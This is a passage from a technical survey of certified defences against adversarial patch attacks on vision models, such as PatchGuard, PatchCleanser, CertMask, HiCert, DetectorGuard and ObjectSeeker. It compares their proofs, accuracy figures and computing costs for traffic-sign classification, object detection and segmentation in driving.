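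A patch m pixels wide touches at most m + b − 1 bands of width b, which is the window formula with a stride of 1. On an image 299 pixels wide, a 42-pixel patch can therefore affect 66 of the 299 votes when the bands are 25 pixels wide. The attacker could move all 66 from the leading class to the runner-up, so certification requires a lead of more than 132 votes. Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of ImageNet images for this patch size, with 44.6% clean accuracy. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, their method certified 57.6% for 5×5-pixel patches, against 30.3% for Chiang and colleagues' bound propagation.

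Voting over bands is slow because the network has to run once for each band. In Xiang and colleagues' measurements, it took 388 milliseconds per image, while PatchGuard with BagNet took 17. Vertical bands also protect poorly against short, wide patches.

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, combine voting with a BagNet-like network that needs only one run. In their defence, BagCert, each local feature casts a vote of 0 or 1 for every class. They also train the network with the vote in place. A step from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which makes its gradient useless for training, so BagCert uses the exact step to compute the votes and a smooth S-shaped curve to compute the gradients. The training objective rewards the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class only up to a fixed margin.

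On CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5×5-pixel patches. It certified 10,000 images in 43 seconds, whereas voting over square blocks took 788 seconds.

Metzen and Yatsura also improved the test itself. The rule that the leader needs a margin of twice the affected votes ignores where those votes are. Xiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with eleven votes in a row, where C is correct and W is wrong:

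C C W C C W C C W C C

In an example where a patch can change three neighbouring votes, the correct class leads 8 to 3. This lead of 5 is too small for a rule that requires a lead of more than 6. But any three neighbours include a wrong vote, so the patch can flip at most two correct ones, and the correct class still wins 6 to 5. BagCert's stricter accounting checks each position separately. Outside any three neighbours, the correct class leads 6 to 2, which is enough to win even if the patch controls the other three votes. Robust masking also certifies the example, by 4 to 2. On ImageNet, checking each position raised the same BagCert model's certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9%.

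Much of PatchGuard's performance also comes from training. Xiang and colleagues trained its BagNet with a mask over the region that held the most evidence for the correct class, so the network learned to rely on the rest. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 13.3% to 26.0% for a 2% patch and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Clipped BagNet reached 7.1% certified accuracy without such training, so 13.3% is the fairer figure to compare it with when judging what masking itself adds.

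Robust masking removes only one window per class, which is a disadvantage when there are several patches. Clipping, which *DetectorGuard* uses, and voting rely only on the number of corrupted features, so they can account for a second patch by adding its features to the count.

### PatchGuard's results and what has overtaken them

PatchGuard reached 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. On the ten classes of ImageNette, it reached 95.0% and 86.7%. It also certified 50.7% of ImageNette images for a patch 96 pixels wide, which covers 18% of the image and can hide the whole object.

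The same bounds can certify that the correct label stays among the model's top five. An image passes if at most four wrong classes have a maximum score above the correct class's minimum. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, this raised clean accuracy to 76.6% and certified accuracy to 52.9%. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet were the only earlier methods that could certify top-k predictions on ImageNet.

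PatchGuard is now outdated as a classifier. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared defences against a square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, placed anywhere in the image. The reported speeds are for one workstation graphics card.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
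| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| Undefended vision transformer | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |

PatchCURE's fastest version keeps the small receptive fields but, instead of robust masking, removes features in pairs of windows and checks whether the resulting predictions agree. PatchCleanser applies the same procedure to the image itself, which is far slower. Work from late 2026 has continued to mask the input image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), for instance, certifies up to 60.0% of traffic-sign images for a 2.4% patch this way.

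A version of PatchCURE built on a BagNet with a 17-pixel receptive field, the same size as PatchGuard's, reached 65.4% clean and 44.1% certified accuracy. Receptive fields this small therefore don't force accuracy as low as PatchGuard's. Better training alone had raised the accuracy of the undefended 17-pixel BagNet from 56.5% in the PatchGuard paper to 67.3% in the PatchCURE paper.

### The cost in clean accuracy

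The main objection to small receptive fields is that they reduce clean accuracy. A feature that depends on only 17 by 17 pixels may cover part of a letter on a sign but not the word. In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues called the conflict between robustness and clean performance "seemingly unresolvable" and argued that a model that loses ten percentage points or more is partly broken even without an attack. A vehicle using such a model would make more mistakes in everyday driving in return for protection against a rare event. The loss also lowers the maximum certified accuracy the model can reach.

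The strongest response used vision transformers, which cut an image into square tiles, usually 16 pixels wide, and turn each into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention can combine information from all the tokens. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses such a network in Levine and Feizi's voting scheme. A transformer can drop the tokens from the blank part of a masked image and process only the rest, whereas a conventional network has to process the blank part too.

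With the same 19-pixel bands, switching from ResNet-50 to a transformer of similar size raised clean accuracy from 51.5% to 63.5% and certified accuracy from 18.3% to 31.6%. A larger transformer with 37-pixel bands reached 73.2% clean accuracy and 38.2% certified accuracy. The same transformer scored 81.8% without the defence, so the defence lowered its clean accuracy by 8.6 points. Salman and colleagues point out that the defended transformer's clean accuracy is only 3 points below that of an undefended ResNet-50.

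Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, reduced the loss further with ECViT. They trained the network to reconstruct missing parts of an image from about 60% of it, then 30%, and finally a single band. This brought clean accuracy to 78.6% and certified accuracy to 41.7%. They also restricted attention to the tokens within each band so that the network could process several bands at once, but ECViT still processed only 2.25 images per second in the PatchCURE comparison.

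It would be easy to conclude that transformers have made small receptive fields nearly free. The undefended networks that Xiang and colleagues trained for PatchCURE suggest a different explanation:

| Network | Receptive field in pixels | Share of the image | Accuracy without defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 100% | 80.1% |
| BagNet | 33 × 33 | 2.2% | 73.0% |
| BagNet | 17 × 17 | 0.6% | 67.3% |
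| Vision transformer | whole image | 100% | 83.7% |
| Vision transformer, wide bands | 224 × 32 | 14.3% | 79.4% |
| Vision transformer, narrow bands | 224 × 16 | 7.1% | 77.4% |
| Vision transformer, squares | 32 × 32 | 2.0% | 72.7% |

Transformers and BagNets have almost the same accuracy when each feature can see only about 2% of the image. Much of the transformers' gain in clean accuracy comes from the shape and size of their receptive fields. A full-height band of the image contains far more information than a small square, and a compact patch still touches only a few bands. Transformers seem to perform better than BagNets when a defence removes some of their features. With PatchCURE's masking, the transformer with 32-pixel square receptive fields certified 46.8% of images, compared with 42.2% for the 33-pixel BagNet.

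A drawback of larger receptive fields is that a patch can reach a larger share of the features. The wide bands don't overlap, so their width and stride are both 32 pixels, and by the window formula a 32-pixel patch can reach ⌈63/32⌉ = 2 of the 7 bands. With 16-pixel bands it can reach ⌈47/16⌉ = 3 of 14, a smaller share. PatchCURE's certified accuracy was accordingly higher with the narrow bands (47.1% against 44.2%), although its clean accuracy was 2 points lower. The version with wide bands also lost certified accuracy fastest as the patch grew, which matters for driving because a patch on a sign takes up more of the image as the vehicle approaches.

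The conflict is therefore much milder than it looked in 2020. PatchCURE's fastest version loses 5.4 points of clean accuracy compared with an undefended transformer. About 4 of those points come from restricting the receptive field and 1 from masking the features. PatchCleanser, which doesn't restrict the receptive field, certifies 17 more images in every hundred, but it processes about two images per second, compared with 190 for PatchCURE's fastest version.

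## Masking the input and checking agreement

A defence can leave the network unchanged and cover part of the image before classifying it, whereas robust masking removes features inside the network. If a grey square hides a whole sticker, the sticker can't affect the prediction. The defender doesn't know where the sticker is, so the defence tries squares in many positions and compares the predictions.

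### Building a mask set

A mask set is a collection of masks such that any allowed patch lies wholly under at least one of them. Masks the same size as the patch would have to occupy every one of its tens of thousands of possible positions, but larger masks can be further apart. Along one axis, let p be the width of the patch, m the width of a mask and s the distance between the left edges of neighbouring masks. The masks cover every patch position if

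m ≥ p + s − 1.

When m equals p + s − 1, a mask fully covers any patch that starts less than s pixels to the right of the mask's left edge. The next mask starts s pixels to the right of that edge, so it covers a patch that starts there.

In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) choose the number of masks first and calculate the mask size from it. For an image n pixels wide and k masks along each axis, the spacing is s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the spacing is s = 33 and the mask width is m = 64. This gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image. With only four masks, each would have to be 128 pixels wide and would hide about a third of the image.

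### Disagreement as an alarm

For certified detection, the defence classifies the received image once without a mask and once with each mask in the set, and raises an alarm if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one. A clean image gets a detection certificate if the classifier labels all its masked versions correctly.

Suppose a patch changes the unmasked prediction to a wrong label. At least one mask hides the patch completely, and with that mask the attacked image is identical to the masked clean image. The classifier therefore gives it the correct label, which disagrees with the unmasked prediction and sets off the alarm.

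*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach with more redundancy. For images of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide and patches 5 pixels wide, it moves a 7-pixel square across the image one pixel at a time, producing a 22-by-22 grid of predictions. The square completely hides a patch away from the border in nine neighbouring positions, which form a 3-by-3 block of the grid. Each 3-by-3 block whose nine predictions agree counts as a vote for that class. If only one class has votes, the defence outputs that class. If several classes have votes, it raises an alarm.

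If the classifier predicts the correct label for all nine squares that hide the patch, the correct class has a vote that the attacker can't remove. If the attacker adds a vote for another class, the alarm is triggered; otherwise, the output is correct. Requiring nine matching predictions also keeps isolated errors on clean images from causing false alarms, though a cluster of errors still does. The full version loosens this requirement by dropping the lowest of the nine confidence scores and requiring the average of the rest to exceed a threshold.

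The known weakness of certified detection is that an attacker can force a permanent alarm. Doing so here is no harder than attacking an undefended network, because any sticker that fools the classifier while visible makes its prediction disagree with the prediction for the masked image that hides the sticker. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is a serious problem for vehicles without a human driver, because nobody can take over when the model abstains.

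### PatchCleanser's two rounds

Recovering the correct label is harder than raising an alarm. Suppose the classifier outputs "speed limit" for 35 masked versions of a sign and "stop" for one. The sign could be a stop sign with a sticker that only this mask hides. It could also be a speed-limit sign with a sticker elsewhere, designed to cause a wrong label only when this mask is present. The 36 labels are the same in both cases, so no rule based on them alone can give the correct label in both.

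PatchCleanser resolves the disagreement with a second mask:

1. Classify the image with each mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Keep it in place, add every mask in the set in turn, and classify the results. If they all have the same label, output that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, output the most common label from step 1.

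For the stop sign, the mask that gives "stop" hides the sticker. Adding a second mask doesn't change the label, so the defence outputs "stop". For the speed-limit sign, the mask that gives "stop" leaves the sticker visible. When one of the second masks hides the sticker, the label changes back to "speed limit", so the defence rejects "stop" and outputs the most common label.

The condition for a certificate is that the classifier F labels the clean image x correctly under every pair of masks:

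F(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = y for all m₁ and m₂ in the mask set.

A mask is 0 where it covers the image and 1 elsewhere. The two masks may be the same, so the condition also applies to each mask on its own. Let x' be any patched version of x, and let m\* be a mask that hides the patch, so that x' ⊙ m\* = x ⊙ m\*. The defence can produce its output at any of the three steps, so the proof has one case for each.

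- **Step 1.** The version masked by m\* gets the correct label y. If all the labels agree, they must all be y.
- **Step 2.** Suppose a mask m gives a wrong label. One of the second masks is m\*, and x' ⊙ m ⊙ m\* is identical to x ⊙ m ⊙ m\*, which gets the label y. Adding m to itself changes nothing and gives the wrong label again. The labels therefore disagree, and the defence rejects m.
- **Step 3.** Suppose the most common label is wrong. Then m\* gave a different label, y, so step 2 tested it. Every image in that test is a clean image under two masks and gets the label y. Step 2 would already have output y, so the defence can't have reached step 3.

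The output is therefore y wherever the patch is and whatever it contains. The proof does not depend on the network's structure, so the defence works with any classifier. To certify an image with 36 masks, the verifier has to run the model 666 times, on 36 single masks and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs.

With a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy. Without the defence, the same transformer's clean accuracy was 84.8%. PatchCleanser's results were slightly lower in the later PatchCURE comparison. Its certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, half the width of the image.

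Certification also depends on what the image shows. Small objects are harder to certify because the masks can hide them completely. Certified accuracy for individual ImageNet classes ranged from 4% to 100%.

The method extends to two patches if each round uses every combination of two masks. Certification must then cover every combination of up to four masks, which takes 66,711 model runs per image with 36 mask positions. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%.

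### CertMask's single round

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to do without the second round. They place the masks so that at least k of them cover the patch wherever it is. A mask of width M covers a patch of width p only if the patch's centre falls within a central strip of the mask that is M − p wide. To get k = 6, they shift the masks so that every patch centre falls within three of these strips along one axis and two along the other.

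The defence classifies every masked version once. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label. If they disagree and one class appears exactly k times, it outputs that class. This rule assumes that the k masks that hide the patch preserve the correct label, while the attacker turns all the other predictions into the same wrong one. In all other cases, the defence outputs the most common label.

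Lyu and colleagues prove that their masks cover every patch position and calculate how many masks this takes. They don't prove that the decision rule gives the correct label, and the rule can fail even when the classifier labels every masked version of the clean image correctly.

Suppose k = 6 and a patch on a stop sign leaves seven versions labelled "stop" and turns all the others into "speed limit". No class appears exactly six times, so the rule outputs the most common label, "speed limit". This could easily happen by accident, because a mask that hides most of the patch may restore the correct label. McCoyd and colleagues saw this in a typical attack image, where a ring of correct predictions surrounded the mask positions that hid the patch completely.

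The rule can also fail when the attacker changes very few predictions. If exactly six versions become "speed limit" and the rest remain "stop", the rule outputs "speed limit". Changing the rule wouldn't solve the problem, because the example of 35 labels against one also works with six masks instead of one. Correct single-mask labels on the clean image are therefore not enough to certify recovery in a single round.

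On ImageNet with a 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues report 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy, the latter 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. Without a proof of the decision rule, the 75.5% can't count as certified recovery. It may be a figure for certified detection, since it is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports with the same type of network.

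Another result suggests that coverage alone adds little. Using the same set of masks six times gave the same accuracy as using it once, 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified for a 3% patch. A deterministic network produces the same output for the same image, so repeated runs add no new evidence.

The claimed advantage in computing cost is also doubtful. For n masks, CertMask needs a number of runs proportional to n, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with n². But CertMask uses far more masks. For a 2% patch, it uses masks 48 pixels wide, and its own formula gives

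⌈3 × 224 / 16⌉ × ⌈2 × 224 / 16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

That is more than the 666 runs PatchCleanser needs in its worst case. Lyu and colleagues give no running times.

PatchCleanser (Xiang et al.) already included, in an appendix, a method called challenger masking, with a complete proof and computation proportional to n. The defence takes two masks that give different labels, a current candidate and a challenger, and applies both at once. If the resulting label matches the challenger's, the challenger becomes the new candidate; otherwise the defence discards it. This repeats until only one label is left.

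If the clean image meets the two-mask condition, challenger masking never eliminates a mask that hides the patch, because adding any other mask still gives the correct label. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 runs. Challenger masking certifies the same images as the two-round method, but its clean accuracy is slightly lower.

### When a mask hides the meaning

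PatchCleanser's condition requires an object to remain recognisable under any two masks. This is hard to meet for traffic signs, because a small symbol in the middle often determines the meaning. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* examined the problem on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes. The patches covered 2.4% of the image, and each of the 36 masks was nearly a third as wide as the image.

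A small network with ordinary training had an error rate of about 3% with a mask at the edge of the image, but 50 to 59% with each of the four central masks. The central masks hide the digits, which makes speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look alike. One wrong answer among the 666 prevents a certificate, and the network certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

The remedy was to train on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks. In half of the pairs, one mask came from the central 4-by-4 block of the mask grid, so that more training images had hidden symbols. The defence stayed the same, so its proof still applied. The table shows the results for the small network and for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The last two columns give accuracy under an actual digital patch attack.

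| Network and training | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy under attack because the networks misclassified the masked signs. Training on masked images corrected this but reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

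The comparison exaggerates how badly PatchCleanser handles signs. Xiang and colleagues also train with randomly placed masks by default, a technique called Cutout, but the sign study did not use it for its networks with ordinary training. Cutout made a similar difference on photographs of house numbers, where the meaning also depends on a small digit, raising a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. The sign study therefore shows that masked training is essential for signs, but not that the study's version of it is better than Cutout.

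Because each image takes 666 runs, the study used only 2,000 of the 12,630 test images. It trained each network once per setting and tested no physical stickers. The attack targeted the undefended network, so an attack that accounted for the defence might lower the figures in the last column, though not the certified accuracies.

### Certificates when masked versions disagree

Certified detection has a similar problem when a mask hides a symbol. Suppose the classifier labels a 50 km/h sign as "100" when one mask covers it. An attacker can place a sticker under that mask, designed to make the classifier also output "100" with every other mask and with no mask. All the predictions then agree on the wrong label, so the defense raises no alarm.

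HiCert, the method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, covers some of these cases by using the classifier's confidence, a score between 0 and 1. It sets a threshold τ and certifies a clean image if every masked version with a wrong label has a confidence below τ. On a received image, it raises an alarm if any masked version has a different label from the unmasked image or a confidence below τ.

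The proof again relies on the mask that hides the patch. Under this mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean one. Suppose the attacked image gets a wrong label without the mask. If the masked image gets the correct label, the two labels differ and the alarm goes off. If the masked image also gets a wrong label, its confidence is below τ, as it is for the masked clean image, and this triggers the alarm whether or not the two wrong labels match.

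With τ = 0.8 and a 2% patch on ImageNet, HiCert reached a certified accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 69.3% for simple agreement. This is almost equal to the clean accuracy of 82.5%. On traffic signs, certified accuracy rose from 74.3% to 91.7%. HiCert can also certify that an alarm will go off for images the model misclassifies even without an attack. Simple agreement could certify only one of the 8,751 such images in the ImageNet test.

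The gain comes with many more false alarms. On ImageNet, the share of correctly classified clean images that triggered an alarm rose from 16.0% to 48.6%. The certified accuracy of 82.0% includes these images, because the certificate guarantees only that an attack will trigger an alarm if it changes the label to a wrong one. The share of all clean images that were correct, certified and free of alarms fell from 69.3% to 42.4%.

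In return, 97.5% of the predictions without an alarm are correct on clean images, compared with 91.3% for simple agreement. But a vehicle that slows down at every alarm would slow down for nearly half of the images it had classified correctly. At τ = 1, HiCert would certify every image and also raise an alarm for every image, so its certified accuracy means little without the false-alarm rate.

### What the extra runs cost

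The table compares how many times each defence has to run the model on one image. Every row uses 36 masks except CertMask's, which uses its own set for a 2% patch.

| Defence | Proven guarantee | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1 |
| Simple agreement or HiCert | detection | 37 |
| PatchCleanser | recovery | 36 to 666 |
| Challenger masking | recovery | 36 to 71 |
| CertMask | no proof of recovery | 1,176 |

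On one graphics card, Xiang and colleagues measured 16.7 milliseconds per image for an undefended vision transformer and an average of 672 milliseconds for PatchCleanser with 36 masks. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 metres in that time. With only four masks, the time fell to 79 milliseconds, or about a metre of travel, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3% and clean accuracy fell by about a point. Several graphics cards can process the masked images in parallel, and Xiang and colleagues also suggest defending only some of the frames in a video.

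These averages are for clean images, where most masked predictions agree. An attacker who can't change the label may still be able to slow the defence by causing disagreements, since each mask that produces a different label leads to more runs. At 16.7 milliseconds each, 666 runs in sequence would take 11 seconds. Challenger masking would limit the delay to about 1.2 seconds.

PatchCURE reduces computation by repeating only the last part of the network. Xiang and colleagues split the network in two. The first part runs once and has small receptive fields, so a patch can affect only a limited window of the feature map it produces. They then apply PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to this map instead of the image, so only the second part of the network runs for each mask. The same proof applies as long as at least one mask covers all the features the patch can affect.

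If the second part accounts for a tenth of the network's computation, then running 36 masks with no disagreement takes 0.9 + 36 × 0.1 = 4.5 times the computation of a normal run, instead of 36 times. PatchCURE's fastest versions are nearly as fast as an undefended network because the repeated part only combines the features linearly and classifies the result.

Engineers can choose where to split the network. Moving the split towards the input leaves fewer layers with small receptive fields, and generally increases both accuracy and computation. Placing the split at the input gives PatchCleanser.

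## Certificates for objects and pixels in camera images

The defences described so far give each image a single label, which suits a cropped photograph of a traffic sign. A driving camera may capture a lorry, two cyclists and a traffic light in one image, and the planning software needs the location of each. Certifying the label "street" for the whole image would not be enough, because a patch could hide both cyclists without changing that label.

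Certificates for driving scenes therefore apply to smaller units, which depend on the task:

- In object detection, the model outputs a list of boxes, each with a class. An object holds a certificate if, for every x' in A(x), the output contains a box that covers more than an agreed share of the object. Certified recall is the share of all labelled objects that hold a certificate.
- In semantic segmentation, the model labels every pixel. Pixel (i, j) holds a certificate if F(x')ᵢⱼ = F(x)ᵢⱼ for every x' in A(x).
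- In multi-label classification, the model answers yes or no for each class, such as "pedestrian" or "traffic light". Class c holds a certificate if the answer for c is correct for every x' in A(x).

An attacker may want to hide a real object or invent a false one. A hidden pedestrian can lead to a collision, and an invented one can make the vehicle brake hard in moving traffic. A certificate for an object covers only hiding, because an empty stretch of road has no object to certify. Pixels and classes exist whether or not an object is present, so their certificates cover both attacks. For example, an attacker can't change a pixel certified as "road" to "car", or a certified "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian".

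### DetectorGuard: a second opinion on every location

*DetectorGuard*, from 2021, was the first certified defence against patches that hide objects from a detector. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second model that predicts only whether there is something at each location:

1. A BagNet with a 33-pixel receptive field turns the image into a map of class scores. The defence sets negative scores to zero.
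2. A window of 8 by 8 features slides over the map. At each position, the defence adds up the scores for each class in the window and credits the totals to every cell inside it.
3. For each cell, the defence keeps the highest total among the object classes and ignores which class it belongs to. The cell becomes 1 if this total exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.
4. Each box from the ordinary detector erases the ones inside it.
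5. If a dense cluster of ones is left over, the defence raises an alarm. Otherwise, it outputs the ordinary detector's boxes.

The opposite mismatch, a box where there are no ones, doesn't trigger an alarm. The second model can therefore miss many objects without making the clean output worse, but the objects it misses get no certificate.

To certify an object, the verifier considers every patch position, sets all the scores the patch can affect to zero and recalculates the map. Zero is the worst case because the defence allows no negative scores. The verifier certifies the object if the ordinary detector finds it in the clean image and a cluster of ones remains inside its true box for every patch position. If an attacker then makes the detector's box disappear, the cluster is left without a matching box, which triggers the alarm.

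The attacker can still avoid the alarm by making the detector output a box that covers the cluster. Under the guarantee, such a box counts as a detection even if it has the wrong class or fills the whole image.

With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, DetectorGuard only slightly lowered average precision on clean images from the KITTI driving dataset, from 93.1 to 92.4. The patch measured 32 by 32 pixels, or 0.6% of the rescaled image. At a setting where the detector finds 80% of objects in clean images, certified recall was 30.6% for patches far from the object, 10.9% for patches close to it and 2.1% for patches on it. A hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images would raise the first two figures only to 32.0% and 11.1% and leave the third unchanged, so the second model is the main limit. Object size also makes certification harder, since 44.6% of the objects in KITTI are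 smaller than the patch.

The defence raised a false alarm on 1.7% of clean images. For a camera that takes 10 images a second, that would be about 600 false alarms an hour, though many would probably come in consecutive frames. When the two models run in parallel on two graphics cards, the defence takes 56.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 55.8 for YOLOv4 alone.

*DetectorGuard* suggests countering invented objects by running a robust classifier on the contents of each box and discarding the boxes it labels as background. This method has no proof of robustness, and a patch that fills most of a box may still pass as an object.

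### ObjectSeeker: masking half the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) returns to masking the input but, unlike PatchCleanser, doesn't need to know the patch size to build its masks. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines at even intervals across the image and blanks out each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked images. It then runs an ordinary detector on all of them and on the unmasked image. If a line doesn't cut through the patch, one of its two masked images contains none of the patch, whatever the patch's shape or size.

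The same car can now appear in dozens of boxes, some around the whole car and others around only its front or rear. The defence discards a box found in a masked image if more than 60% of the box's area lies inside a box of the same class found in the unmasked image. On a clean image, this removes most of the duplicates. The defence then groups the remaining boxes by overlap and merges each group into one box.

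Let b be the object's true box, m a box from a masked image, and τ the 60% threshold. The object holds a certificate if, for every patch position, some mask hides the entire patch and leaves a box m of the correct class with

(τ|m| − |m \ b|) / |b| > T.

Here |m| is the area of m, and |m \ b| is the area of the part of m that lies outside the object. The certificate guarantees that the final output contains a box b' of the correct class that covers more than a share T of the object:

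|b ∩ b'| / |b| > T.

The attacker can't change m, because the patch isn't visible in that masked image. If the first step keeps m, merging can only enlarge it. If a box from the unmasked image replaces m, the two boxes share an area of more than τ|m|. At most |m \ b| of this area can lie outside the object, so the rest must lie on it.

For example, suppose a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and a patch covers part of its left side. A mask hides the left half of the car, and the detector draws a box 55 pixels wide around the right half, 5 pixels of which extend beyond the car. The bound is

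(0.6 × 3,300 − 300) / 6,000 = 0.28.

The output will therefore contain a "car" box that covers more than 28% of the car. Even if m matched the true box perfectly, the bound would be only 60%.

Xiang and colleagues set T to zero in their main results, so any box that overlaps the object counts, even one that fills the whole image. They point out that a defence with alarms could meet this criterion by outputting image-sized boxes of every class instead of raising an alarm. With T at zero, certified recovery of an object is therefore no stronger than certified detection.

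A stricter measure, intersection over union, divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover together, so it penalises oversized boxes. A variant of ObjectSeeker guaranteed a value above 0.5 for 48.3% of objects in VOC, a set of everyday photographs, but only for patches far from the object.

The table shows results on KITTI for a square patch covering 1% of the image, with T at zero. "Far" means more than a tenth of the image away from the object. YOLOR and Swin are two ordinary detectors.

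| Defence and detector | Clean average precision | Certified, patch far | Certified, patch near | Certified, patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, YOLOR | 93.2 | none | none | none |
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR | 93.0 | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | 92.9 | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| ObjectSeeker, Swin | 89.4 | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% |

The 82.3% is higher than the 80% of objects that the detector finds in clean images at this setting because the certificate requires only some overlap, while a detection in a clean image requires an intersection over union above 0.5.

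The last column also applies to an attacker who can put the patch anywhere, since positions on the object are the hardest to defend. A line that misses such a patch often cuts the object in two, and the detector has to recognise it from what is left. Stricter values of T reduce certified recall further. On VOC, it was 18.0% for patches on the object with T at zero, but averaged only about 4% over the full range of T. For patches far from the object, it was 58.9% with T at zero and averaged 34.5%. The defence is therefore much stronger against a patch on a roadside billboard than against a sticker on the back of a van.

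ObjectSeeker does not protect against false objects. It outputs every box from the unmasked image and can add a false box from any masked image in which the patch is visible, so it probably makes false objects easier to create.

Running the detector 121 times per image is also slow. With 10 lines in each direction instead of 30, the defence took 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics card and 117 on eight. Reducing the image size from 1,280 to 640 pixels cut this to 40 milliseconds and barely changed certified recall.

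### Certificates for every pixel

Masking is harder to use for segmentation because the model also has to label the pixels under the mask. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces Demasked Smoothing, in which a second network fills in the masked area from its surroundings and an ordinary segmentation model then labels the completed image. The proof doesn't require the filled-in content to be accurate, but poor content leads to fewer certificates.

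For certified recovery, the method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and creates five masked versions. The first version shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each column is visible in exactly one version. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two versions. If a pixel gets the same label in all five versions of the clean image, it keeps that label in at least three under attack, and the label wins the majority vote. In general, if a patch can affect T versions, the method needs at least 2T + 1 versions. The drawback is that the network has to reconstruct four fifths of the image in each version.

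Certified detection uses the same agreement check as for whole images, but the masks are full-height or full-width strips, and each pixel has its own alarm. It outputs the ordinary segmentation of the unmasked image.

On ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes, the method certified 63% of pixels for detection with a patch covering 1% of the image, and 46% for recovery with a patch covering 0.5%. A pixel lacks a detection certificate when the versions of the clean image disagree on it, so the method would raise false alarms on up to 37% of the pixels in clean images.

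The share of pixels certified is also a poor measure of safety. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high takes up 0.2% of an image of 1,000 by 500 pixels. A model could certify 63% of the image, or even 99%, without certifying any part of the pedestrian. The definition also allows a certified pixel to have the wrong label, as long as the label stays the same.

Processing the 2,000 validation images on five graphics cards took 1.2 hours for recovery (2.2 seconds per image) and 2 hours for detection (3.6 seconds per image), which is far too slow for driving.

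### Certificates for a list of labels

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats multi-label classification as one yes-or-no question per class and protects each answer with a certified defence for single-label classification, in this case PatchCleanser. Each run of the network outputs predictions for all classes, so the defence can reuse the same runs on masked images for every class.

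If the attacker has only one patch, the guaranteed recall can be higher than the separate certificates suggest. Suppose an image contains a car, a bicycle and a pedestrian, and none of them is certified individually. A patch on the left could hide the car or the bicycle, and a patch on the right could hide the pedestrian. No single patch can hide all three, so at least one is still detected. The verifier counts the vulnerable objects at each patch position and takes the highest count. Here that is two, so the guaranteed recall is one third instead of zero. The guarantee doesn't identify which object will be detected.

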